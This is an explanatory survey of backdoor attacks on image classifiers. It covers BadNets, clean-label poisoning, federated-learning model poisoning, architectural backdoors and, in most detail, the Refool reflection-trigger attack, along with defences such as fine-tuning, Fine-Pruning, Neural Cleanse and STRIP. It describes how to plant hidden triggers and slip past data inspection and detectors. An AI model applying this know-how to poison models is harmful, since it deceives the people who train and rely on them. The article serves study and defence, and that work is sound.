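# Reflection, federated-learning and architectural backdoors in machine learning

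## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can insert one

In machine learning, a backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule in a model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance or any wrong output. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it, which it reports as a speed limit. An attacker can insert a backdoor by adding doctored images to the training set, by taking part in the joint training of a shared model, or by writing it into the model's architecture, which is the set of operations and connections that turn an input into an output. These methods differ in what the attacker needs and in what evidence the victim can find.

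### BadNets and the two measurements

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces the first hidden Trojan in a neural network to Geigel in 2013. Most later work on images starts from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user without the computing power to train a network. The user sends the training data and the network's specification to an outside trainer, and accepts the trained network if it does well enough on validation images that the trainer never saw. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a small patch, the trigger, to each copy, and changes the copies' labels to a chosen target class. Training on the mixture teaches the network to recognise objects by their appearance and to answer with the target class whenever the patch is present.

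The group tried this first on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained 90 networks, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a harder test on road signs, the networks mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The group also put a real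 Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Two measurements describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly, $\Pr[f(x)=y]$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its true label. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only the inputs that did not belong to the target class in the first place:

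$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits the condition after the bar from its formula. Without it, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Some attackers have no target class and want any wrong answer. For these attacks, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) measures success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs, so a model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 17% scores 80%.

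A test on clean data measures only the first of these quantities. It uses images without the trigger, on which a backdoored network and one without a backdoor do about equally well. In the MNIST case, the corner that holds the bright pixel is dark in every ordinary image, so ordinary test images would never set off the rule, however many were used. A suspicious user could add patches of her own, but she would have to guess the right one. A 3-by-3 block of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits into a 28-by-28 image in 676 positions, which gives 346,112 candidates. Grey tones, other sizes and triggers that cover the whole image would add more.

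### Poisoning, adversarial examples and correct labels

Data poisoning and backdoor attacks overlap, but neither is a subset of the other. Data poisoning covers any attack that works by manipulating training data, and many such attacks involve no trigger. Some aim to lower overall accuracy, and others to make the model misjudge particular test inputs chosen in advance. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has learned to label photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, which a few test photographs of Obama would expose. With a backdoor, the model would recognise Obama correctly but label anybody's face as Gates when a certain symbol appeared next to it. An attacker can also insert a backdoor without changing the training data, by editing the model's weights or architecture.

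Adversarial examples require no tampering with the model. The attacker takes an honestly trained model and computes a small change to an input that makes the model produce a wrong output. Gu and colleagues liken these examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. A backdoor, by contrast, is inserted deliberately, and the attacker can choose a trigger that is convenient to use. Wang and colleagues add that an adversarial change is specific to one image, whereas a trigger works on images of every kind. This second distinction is less firm, because Gu and colleagues point to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool an honest model on many different images.

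In BadNets, a poisoned-label attack, a doctored stop sign in the training set is labelled "speed limit", and anyone who looks at the image and its label can see the mistake. Tsipras and colleagues showed that such pairs are easy to find. They hid 100 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the whole set by how poorly each label matched that classifier's output. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

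A clean-label attack alters training images but leaves their labels correct. Simply adding the patch to images that already belong to the target class hardly works. Even at a poisoning level of 25%, Tsipras and colleagues saw the attack success rate pass 50% for only one class. The model can already classify a bird by its beak and wings, so learning the patch helps it little. The researchers therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the patch. One method uses an image-generating network to blend an image partway towards another class, such as a frog towards a horse, while a person would still call it a frog. The other applies an adversarial perturbation. Both methods make the ordinary features less reliable, so learning the patch helps the model more.

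The patch could still reveal which images were poisoned. Tsipras and colleagues tried a fainter patch during training. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes another clean-label attack, in which the attacker hides the trigger in the poisoned images and keeps it secret until test time. A trigger that looks like an ordinary feature of a photograph, such as a reflection in a window, also avoids this problem.

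### Federated learning and secure aggregation

All of this assumes a training set collected in one place, which federated learning does not need. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data such as the photographs and messages on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the global model, which is the current version of the model all participants share, to a random fraction of them. Each selected participant trains the model further on its own data and sends back the resulting update, but not the data. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, to produce the global model for the next round.

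A malicious participant can poison its own images, as in BadNets. It can also ignore the prescribed training and send arbitrary model updates, which researchers call model poisoning. Abbasi and colleagues cite attacks in which one participant, or a small group acting together, inserts a backdoor into the global model.

The natural response is to examine the updates, but this threatens privacy because updates can leak information about the data behind them. For some simple text models, McMahan and colleagues point out, an update reveals exactly which words a user has typed. Because averaging needs only the sum of the updates, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only that sum. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains the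 central technique, in which every pair of participants agrees on two random masks that add up to zero.

Suppose that three participants have the updates 4, 7 and 1. The first and second agree on the masks +5 and −5, the first and third on +2 and −2, and the second and third on +3 and −3. The first then sends 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, the second 7 − 5 + 3 = 5, and the third 1 − 2 − 3 = −4. The server learns nothing useful from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 12, the sum of the true updates. The real protocol does this with long lists of integers and still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, so one run covers hundreds of them at most and a larger system splits them into groups. The server sees a sum for each group, and the masks hide a malicious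 participant's update just as they hide an honest one's.

### Weights, architecture and retraining

Gu and colleagues write one layer of a neural network as $a_i=\phi(w_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$. The layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by the numbers $w_i$, adds the numbers $b_i$, and passes the result through a fixed function $\phi$. Training sets $w_i$ and $b_i$, which people loosely call the weights. The architecture consists of the number and size of the layers, the choice of $\phi$, and the connections between the parts. A designer normally settles these before training starts. For example, a single neuron with a weight of 2, an added constant of −1 and a rule that negative results become zero turns an input of 3 into 5. Training can change the 2 and the −1, but the neuron will still multiply, add and replace negative results with zero.

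In BadNets, Gu and colleagues leave the architecture unchanged because the user specifies it in their scenario. The easiest design would add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, but the trainer can't do this and has to fit both the normal task and the backdoor into the weights of the network the user ordered. An attacker who can change the architecture can instead build the backdoor into the network's operations and connections. Some of these architectural backdoors are weight-agnostic, meaning they work the same whatever values the weights take.

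The usual remedies for a backdoor act on the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights for a while, generally in smaller steps. Retraining from scratch discards them and starts again from random values. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, took under an hour in their experiments, while training it from scratch takes more than six days. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor that sits in the weights, since none of the old weights survive.

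Retraining only part of a network may leave a backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored network for American road signs to Swedish ones by retraining only the last three layers. The adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from one without the backdoor. Neither fine-tuning nor full retraining changes the architecture, so a backdoor built into the architecture can survive both.

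### Three threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker in the first row of the table, who can change some training samples and their labels but cannot access the training process or the finished model. This attacker could be a malicious data curator or crowdworker.

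| What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot touch | What the victim can inspect | Must the attacker alter the input at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training images, sometimes with their labels | The training process, the architecture, the finished model | The training data, the weights, the model's answers | Usually: the attacker edits the image or puts the trigger in front of the camera |
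| One or more participants in federated learning: their data, their local training, the updates they send | The server, and the other participants' data and updates | The global model, and single updates unless secure aggregation hides them; never the participants' data | Not always: a semantic backdoor responds to a feature of the unmodified input, such as a car's colour |
| The model definition: its operations and connections | The victim's training data, training run and learned weights | The definition, the data and the weights | Usually: a pattern in the input sets off the added operations |

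The attacker in BadNets, who trains the model, fits none of these rows. This attacker runs the entire training process and can even set weights by hand, but is not allowed to change the architecture.

The last column gives the usual case for each route. Krčo and colleagues observe that nearly all the earlier attacks they cite need the attacker to modify the input when the model is in use. Their own attack avoids this by fine-tuning speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice is the trigger. A compromised Whisper-medium model replaced the transcript with the attacker's text for 90.2% of new recordings of the target speaker, with a false-positive rate of 1.7% on other speakers. Triggers that work without the attacker modifying the input are therefore possible outside federated learning too.

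### The standard defences

Researchers tend to test new backdoors against the same few defences. The simplest is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training on images she trusts and expects the changes to the weights to remove the backdoor. This assumes that clean images activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, because training has little effect on inactive neurons. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero on a face recogniser, but only from 77% to 43.5% on a recogniser of spoken digits and from 99.1% to 92.1% on road signs.

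Liu and colleagues proposed Fine-Pruning, in which the defender runs clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes what is left. The defence relies on the backdoor being either in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs or in active neurons where fine-tuning can remove it. The attack success rate fell to 2% on spoken digits and 28.8% on road signs. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the backdoor in the same neurons as the normal behaviour, and Fine-Pruning cut its success rate on spoken digits from 78% to zero. They tested one family of image-style networks. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign model, the model's performance dropped rapidly.

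Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, an optimiser searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all other images to that class. The defender suspects any class whose patch is far smaller than the rest. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small and works on any input, and that most classes have no backdoor.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the usual cut-off as an anomaly index of 2. The index is the distance of the smallest patch from the median patch size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median of all the patches' distances from that size. If the median size is 100, the median absolute deviation 10 and the smallest patch 40, the index is 60 divided by 14.826, or about 4, so the defender raises the alarm. Papers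 such as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still use the method as a benchmark, but it is known to fail even on some of the small patches it was designed to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck before it finds the trigger. It can also find a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody attacked. For the airplane class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the reconstructed patch looked like an airplane. No class exceeded the threshold in the tests of the architectural attack in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024).

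*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with a series of other images and flags the input if the model's answers hardly vary. When a clean handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model classifies the results as various digits, but it classifies an 8 with the trigger as the target class every time. The method assumes that the trigger works on any input and is strong enough to dominate the blend; the trigger's size matters little. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 1% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall on three image collections. It can detect a backdoor only when someone submits an input with the trigger, so it cannot show whether a model is backdoored before the first attack.

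Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, looks for poisoned images in the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records how its last hidden layer responds to each image, and splits each class into two groups by those responses. A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, while poisoned images form a small group of their own because the network reaches the same label through different features. In the experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned data landed in a separate group. The method assumes that poisoned images separate in that layer and make up less than half of their class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. The defender also needs the training data, which a federated server never has. With an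 architectural backdoor, every training image may be clean, which would leave no poisoned images to find.

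## How a reflection in glass becomes a trigger

A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint reflection of whatever is on the photographer's side of the glass. Such reflections are common, so a person checking training data has little reason to suspect an image that contains one. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this in an attack called Refool. The attacker adds artificial reflections to some training images of the target class and leaves the labels correct, which makes Refool a clean-label attack. A model trained on these images learns to associate reflections with the target class. At test time, the attacker adds a reflection to an image of another class, and the model usually assigns it to the target class.

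### The image model

A camera pointed at a window records the light from behind the glass plus the light that the glass reflects. Liu, Ma and colleagues write the resulting photograph as a sum:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + x_R \otimes k$$

Here $x$ is the clean background image, $x_R$ is the image to be reflected, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the poisoned result. The kernel $k$ is a small grid of weights. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of $x_R$ with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The kernel determines whether the reflection looks sharp, blurred or doubled.

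A reflection is sharp when the reflected objects and the objects behind the glass are in roughly the same focal plane. The kernel then reduces to one number, the intensity $\alpha$. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, suppose a background pixel is 0.60, the reflection at the same place is 0.50, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The new pixel is 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. The reflection can only brighten the background, and it leaves the background unchanged where the reflection image is black.

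More often, the camera focuses on the object behind the glass, while the reflected scene is at another distance and out of focus. The kernel is then a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which the nearest pixels count most. The blur softens edges and removes small details. For example, if a reflection pixel of 0.50 lies between two pixels of 0.10, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the blurred value is 0.30.

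Thick glass produces a double image because light bounces off both of its surfaces. The kernel for a double image has two non-zero weights a few pixels apart. In the first example, the main copy still adds 0.10 to the background pixel. If the second copy has an intensity of 0.1 and places a reflection pixel of 0.80 on the same spot, it adds another 0.08, for a result of 0.78.

The sum describes light well, but it is only approximate for ordinary image files because the camera has already adjusted their brightness values for display. Refool's reflections are therefore simulations. To avoid this approximation, *Removing Reflections from RAW Photos* (Kee, Pikielny and colleagues, 2025) uses unadjusted sensor data. It reports that earlier removal systems, which used adjusted images at low resolution, produced inaccurate colours.

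### Choosing the reflections

Some pictures make better triggers than others. If the reflected picture is too small, the network may not learn it, and if it is too strong, a person may notice it. Liu, Ma and colleagues therefore ranked their candidates by trying them out. They drew 5,000 images at random from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday photographs, and gave each a score of 1. In the first round they picked 200 at random, blended each into one training image of the target class, and trained a trial model on the result. They then added the 200 reflections to validation images from the other classes and counted how often the trial model answered with the target class. The new score of reflection $i$ is

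$$W_i = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x + x_R^i \otimes k) = y_{\text{adv}}\right]$$

where $D_{\text{val}}$ is the validation set, $f$ is the trial model, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the target class, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The validation set held 100 images from each class except the target. The group ran the selection on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs that they had cut down to 13 classes, so a reflection that fooled the trial model every time would have scored 1,200.

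Candidates left out of a round receive the median of the new scores. Suppose the attacker keeps three reflections per round, and they score 900, 600 and 150. Every untried candidate then gets 600. The reflection that scored 900 stays for the next round, while an untried candidate replaces the one that scored 150. On GTSRB, this search found effective reflections within nine rounds. The attacker no longer needs the trial models after the search, because the victim trains their own.

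The published code differs slightly from this description. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents software for comparing backdoor attacks, and the developer of its Refool module consulted Refool's first author about the differences. According to TrojanVision's *clean label* documentation, which covers that module, the original code picks reflections at random, favouring those with higher scores, while the paper takes the top 200. The code generates at most 160 candidates but needs 200, so some repeat. Its trial models start from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a step the paper does not mention. The original code also leaves out the final attack. The TrojanZoo module adds it using only the best reflection, so its results are for a version of Refool with a fixed trigger.

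### Poisoning and training

In the paper's final attack, the attacker takes some images of the target class, blends a randomly chosen reflection from the set of 200 into each, using a random kernel type, and returns them to the training set with their labels unchanged. The victim then trains the model as usual. The attacker needs no access to the training run or the finished model.

A plain patch on correctly labelled images hardly works as a trigger. A reflection differs from a patch in that it covers much of the image and interferes with the object. In a side experiment, Tsipras and colleagues mixed each image with a picture from another collection before adding the patch. The mixing made the image harder to classify, and the attack worked better than with the patch alone. A reflection may both obscure the object and serve as the trigger, though Liu, Ma and colleagues did not test this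 explanation.

They used many reflections instead of one fixed pattern mainly to avoid notice. Real reflections vary from scene to scene, and someone who found the same ghostly picture in 50 photographs would become suspicious. The variety also affects what the model has to learn. On CTSRD, a collection of Chinese traffic signs, the attack poisoned 0.91% of the training data. That is about 18 images by the counts in the paper's supplement, so the training data included at most 18 of the 200 reflections. At test time they drew reflections from all 200, and the attack succeeded 91.70% of the time. Most of the 200 were not in the training data, so the model must have learned something that the reflections have in common. However, all of them came from the same selected set and the same three kernels, so this result does not show that an arbitrary reflection would work.

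The reflections selected on GTSRB also worked on four other datasets without a new search. They were everyday photographs from PascalVOC, unrelated to German traffic signs, and the victim's training ties them to whichever class the attacker has poisoned. The attacker still has to place altered images in the new training set, but doesn't need that set to choose the reflections. Liu, Ma and colleagues did not report how 200 randomly chosen reflections would have done on the other four datasets, so we don't know how much the search helped there.

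### Results on five datasets

The group tested three traffic-sign datasets (GTSRB, BelgiumTSC and CTSRD), a celebrity-face dataset called PubFig, and 12 classes from ImageNet. The training sets were small, with 2,028 to 12,406 images. The victim used ResNet-34, a common image classifier, and the group repeated the ImageNet test with another design, DenseNet-121. In each test, the group poisoned 20% of the images in the target class. The table shows their results and those of three earlier attacks, BadNets, CL and SIG.

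| Dataset | Share of all training data poisoned | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with Refool | Success of BadNets | Success of CL | Success of SIG | Success of Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3.16% | 87.40% | 86.30% | 24.12% | 78.03% | 73.26% | 91.67% |
| BelgiumTSC | 2.31% | 99.89% | 99.51% | 11.40% | 46.25% | 51.89% | 85.70% |
| CTSRD | 0.91% | 97.11% | 95.01% | 25.24% | 63.63% | 57.39% | 91.70% |
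| PubFig | 0.57% | 91.31% | 91.12% | 42.86% | 78.67% | 69.01% | 81.30% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 3.27% | 91.78% | 90.32% | 15.77% | 55.38% | 63.84% | 82.11% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 3.27% | 93.01% | 92.63% | 20.14% | 67.43% | 68.00% | 75.16% |

Refool succeeded between 75.16% and 91.70% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.19 to 2.10 percentage points. On GTSRB, poisoning more of the target class raised the success rate until 40% of the class was poisoned, after which the rate levelled off.

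Liu, Ma and colleagues state that accuracy fell by less than 3% in all their tests, but this holds only for the target class they used in the main experiments. In the supplement, they tried four other target classes on GTSRB. The attack worked about as well, with success rates from 87.98% to 91.81%, but for two of these classes clean accuracy fell from the unpoisoned model's 87.40% to 81.75% and 81.29%, losses of 5.65 and 6.11 points. A victim who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

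It is also unclear how the group counted successes. The paper defines the success rate as the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class once they contain a reflection. But the README for the released code describes measuring accuracy on images with reflections and subtracting it from one, which counts every wrong answer as a success. By that method, an unpoisoned GTSRB model with 87.40% accuracy would score 12.6% even if reflections had no effect on it. Reflections can have an effect, as in a natural photograph in the supplement where a classifier mistook a black bear seen with reflections for a rocking chair, with 82% confidence.

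For GTSRB, the group published a confusion matrix, which compares true classes with predicted ones, and they report that images with reflections were classified as the target class. The problem is therefore probably small on that dataset. They didn't publish a confusion matrix for the other four datasets or test an unpoisoned model on the same reflections.

Repeated runs also gave somewhat different results. In the README's sample results for four GTSRB classes, accuracy was 84.7% to 96.7% on ordinary images and 2.2% to 11.9% on images with reflections. The standard deviations for the images with reflections ranged from 2.8 to 6.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that results change with the network's starting weights and the training method, and leave this instability for future work.

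### Sharp, blurred and doubled reflections

Liu, Ma and colleagues compared the three kinds of reflection by repeating the GTSRB attack with one kind at a time. They also used structural similarity and mean square error to measure how much each kind altered the training images. Structural similarity equals 1 for two identical images, and mean square error is the average squared difference between their pixels.

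| Reflection | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Structural similarity | Mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, same focal plane | 87.30% | 83.59% | 0.883 | 62.11 |
| Blurred, out of focus | 90.46% | 85.00% | 0.896 | 60.54 |
| Doubled, thick glass | 90.33% | 85.63% | 0.786 | 95.87 |
| Random mixture | 91.67% | 86.30% | 0.828 | 73.44 |

The mixture had the highest attack success and clean accuracy, but only by about a point over the blurred and doubled kinds. Results varied so much between runs that this gap could be chance. The differences in distortion are larger. Doubled reflections changed the images most, because they add a second copy of the picture, and blurred ones changed them least. An attacker who cared most about going unnoticed would lose little success or accuracy by using only blurred reflections.

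### Comparison with earlier attacks

CL is the clean-label attack by Tsipras and colleagues. SIG comes from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. It adds faint vertical stripes to images of the target class and also leaves the labels alone. The stripes follow a sine wave,

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

where $v(i,j)$ is the amount added to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves across the image, and $\Delta$ is their strength. Every poisoned image receives the same stripes.

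In Liu, Ma and colleagues' comparison, BadNets succeeds only 24.12% of the time on GTSRB, although it succeeded more than 90% of the time on stop signs in Gu and colleagues' own tests. The most likely explanation is that Liu, Ma and colleagues ran BadNets without changing any labels, and the attack depends on changed labels.

The researchers' account is inconsistent about whether they changed labels when they ran BadNets. They list BadNets as an attack that changes labels in a summary of attack settings, and they write that they ran each earlier attack with the default settings from its own paper, with details in the appendix. But the appendix mentions only "two baselines", CL and SIG, and gives no training settings for BadNets. The caption to the main results states that they poisoned 20% of the images in the target class. If this includes BadNets, there was nothing to relabel, because those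 images already had the target label.

The low scores fit this reading, because BadNets needs very little poison when the labels are changed. Tsipras and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 of the 50,000 training images altered, or 0.15%. A rate of 24.12% looks much more like the weak results they got when they kept the labels correct.

The BelgiumTSC figure supports the same conclusion. If 20% of the target class is 2.31% of all training images, the target class makes up about 11.6% of the training set. If the test set has the same mix and the group counted test images already in the target class, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 11.6%. BadNets scored 11.40%, so it may not have planted a working backdoor there.

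Another possible cause is data augmentation, in which the trainer adds randomly altered copies of the training images. When Tsipras and colleagues trained their clean-label attack with random flips and crops, a patch in a single corner became almost useless. Liu, Ma and colleagues cropped and rotated their traffic signs and faces, which could have damaged the BadNets patch in the same way. But they describe no such step for ImageNet, where BadNets scored only 15.77% with ResNet-34, so augmentation may have lowered some of the scores but can't explain all the low ones. The BadNets column probably shows how a patch performs when the attacker isn't allowed to change labels, and it isn't evidence that Refool outperforms BadNets as Gu and colleagues designed it.

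CL and SIG are fairer comparisons because they also leave labels correct. Refool had a higher success rate than both in all six tests, beating the better of the two by 2.63 points on PubFig at the least and 33.81 on BelgiumTSC at the most. The narrow PubFig margin doesn't reflect CL's effect on clean accuracy, which fell to 78.50% there but stayed at 91.12% with Refool.

Both of these attacks can succeed more often if the attacker uses a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time, when nobody may be inspecting the images. Tsipras and colleagues raised success rates from just over 20% to nearly 100% this way. Barni and colleagues, working with 16 classes of GTSRB, used stronger stripes at test time and raised the success rate from 26% to 78% for a danger sign and from 39% to 87% for a speed-limit sign. These are averages over the seven classes that were easiest to attack. Liu,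 Ma and colleagues' supplement lists no stronger test-time trigger in its settings for CL and SIG, so both attacks may have had room to improve. For SIG, at least, the 73.26% they report on GTSRB is well within the range of Barni and colleagues' results.

Refool also had an advantage over SIG because it searched thousands of candidates for its triggers, while SIG used fixed stripes. Pang and colleagues complain that researchers often test backdoor attacks with different triggers, datasets and networks, and then draw conclusions that cannot be compared. The comparison here used the same datasets and networks, but more effort went into choosing Refool's triggers.

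Refool's reflections altered the images less than SIG and CL did. Over 500 random images from CTSRD, the mean square error was 75.30 for Refool, 201.55 for SIG and 273.73 for CL. This error measures changes in pixels, not what a person would notice, and the group reports no test with human viewers. A person may overlook a large change that looks like a reflection but spot a much smaller one that looks unnatural. This favours Refool if its reflections are convincing, but some of the artificial ones may not be.

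Refool still requires an attacker to poison a fifth of the target class, which is a large share. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data than attacks that change labels, and succeed less often. Barni and colleagues put the difference in data at about a factor of ten. But *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that alters only 0.5% of the target class, a fortieth of Refool's share, and the attacker needs to know only some representative examples of that class. However, its trigger is a computed pattern, which lacks the innocent appearance of a reflection.

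## How well reflection backdoors resist detection and removal

Liu, Ma and colleagues presented Refool as resistant to the leading defences of 2020, based on their own tests, mostly on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Later researchers removed most of the backdoor on the same dataset with ordinary fine-tuning, and one detection method found it in every affected model, though it also raised false alarms.

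### The original tests

In the first test, the group held back 10% of the clean training data and fine-tuned the backdoored model on it for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The success rate of CL, the clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, dropped from 78.3% to 20% after one epoch. SIG, the attack with faint stripes, dropped from 73.0% to 25% after four. Refool still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 epochs. Liu, Ma and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data can't erase reflections as easily as a random pattern because reflections are a natural and fundamental type of feature.

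In the second test, the group pruned neurons from one late layer. CL's success rate fell from 76% to 8.3% with 60% of the neurons removed, and SIG's fell from 73% to 16.5% with 50% removed. Refool's success rate stayed much higher than either until 80% were removed. The group describes only the pruning step, although Fine-Pruning normally includes fine-tuning afterward.

Neural Cleanse also missed Refool. Its anomaly index stayed below 2, the usual threshold, for the backdoored models on all five datasets. This is unsurprising, because Refool's varied reflections are very different from the single small patch that Neural Cleanse is designed to find.

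In the last main test, Liu, Ma and colleagues gave the defender more help by assuming it already knew the trigger was a reflection. They ran reflection-removal software on the poisoned training data and retrained the model.

| Dataset | Refool's success before removal | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 91.67% | 85.01% |
| BelgiumTSC | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| CTSRD | 91.70% | 83.09% |
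| PubFig | 81.30% | 68.42% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 75.16% | 28.07% |

The body of the paper gives only the GTSRB result, which has the smallest drop of the six. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell by more than half. The researchers suspect that natural noise in ImageNet photographs makes any trigger easier to remove. They suggest using stronger reflections, which they did not test and which would be easier for a person to see. Alternatively, the software may work better on everyday photographs than on road signs and cropped faces, but the researchers did not measure how much of each reflection it removed.

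CL and SIG did worse than Refool in this test on every dataset, falling to 18.18% and 17.29% on GTSRB. However, the defender had an easier task against SIG, because SIG puts the same stripes on every image and the defender could simply subtract them. Refool's varied triggers give it an advantage because the software has to estimate a different reflection for each image.

Cleaning up the test images did little to stop Refool. Without any cleaning, clean accuracy was 86.30% and the attack success rate was 91.67%. JPEG compression, smoothing and reducing the number of pixel values all left the success rate between 89% and 92%. Rebuilding each image from small pieces left it at 89.09% and cut clean accuracy to 11.35%, too low for the model to be useful. The paper gives the dataset for these tests as CTSRD, but the starting figures match those it reports for GTSRB.

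### Why the fine-tuning test was weak

Liu, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn the image into features, and the last layer sets how much each feature counts towards each class. If an earlier layer had learned to detect reflections, fine-tuning the last layer could reduce that feature's influence but could not remove the feature.

They also used a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 at the start of the original training. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. All three attacks faced the same conditions, so the comparison was fair, but it shows little about a defender who retrains the whole network in larger steps.

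Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger test in *Neural Attention Distillation*, which Refool co-author Xingjun Ma also worked on. They used the published Refool code to poison 8% of the GTSRB training data, up from 3.16% in the original test, and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1. The attack succeeded 95.16% of the time. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, half the share in the 2020 test, but fine-tuned with a starting learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the 2020 rate. The defender also randomly cropped, flipped and partly masked the images.

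With these settings, fine-tuning cut Refool's success rate to 14.38%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.38% to 80.34%. The table compares this result with those for five other attacks and three other defences. The Refool results are from GTSRB and those for the other attacks are from CIFAR-10, so comparisons between rows are approximate.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Mode connectivity repair | Neural Attention Distillation |
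|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| CL | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |

Refool had the second-lowest success rate after fine-tuning. CL, which one epoch of fine-tuning had almost removed in the 2020 test, still succeeded 75.08% of the time. Which attack survives fine-tuning better therefore depends on the setup, and this weakens the argument that reflections resist fine-tuning because they are natural features.

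After Fine-Pruning, Refool's attack success rate was still 63.49%, but BadNets' was 99.73%, so reflections are probably not the reason the defence failed. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect the cause is their network's last convolutional layer, which has so few neurons that normal and backdoor behaviour probably share them.

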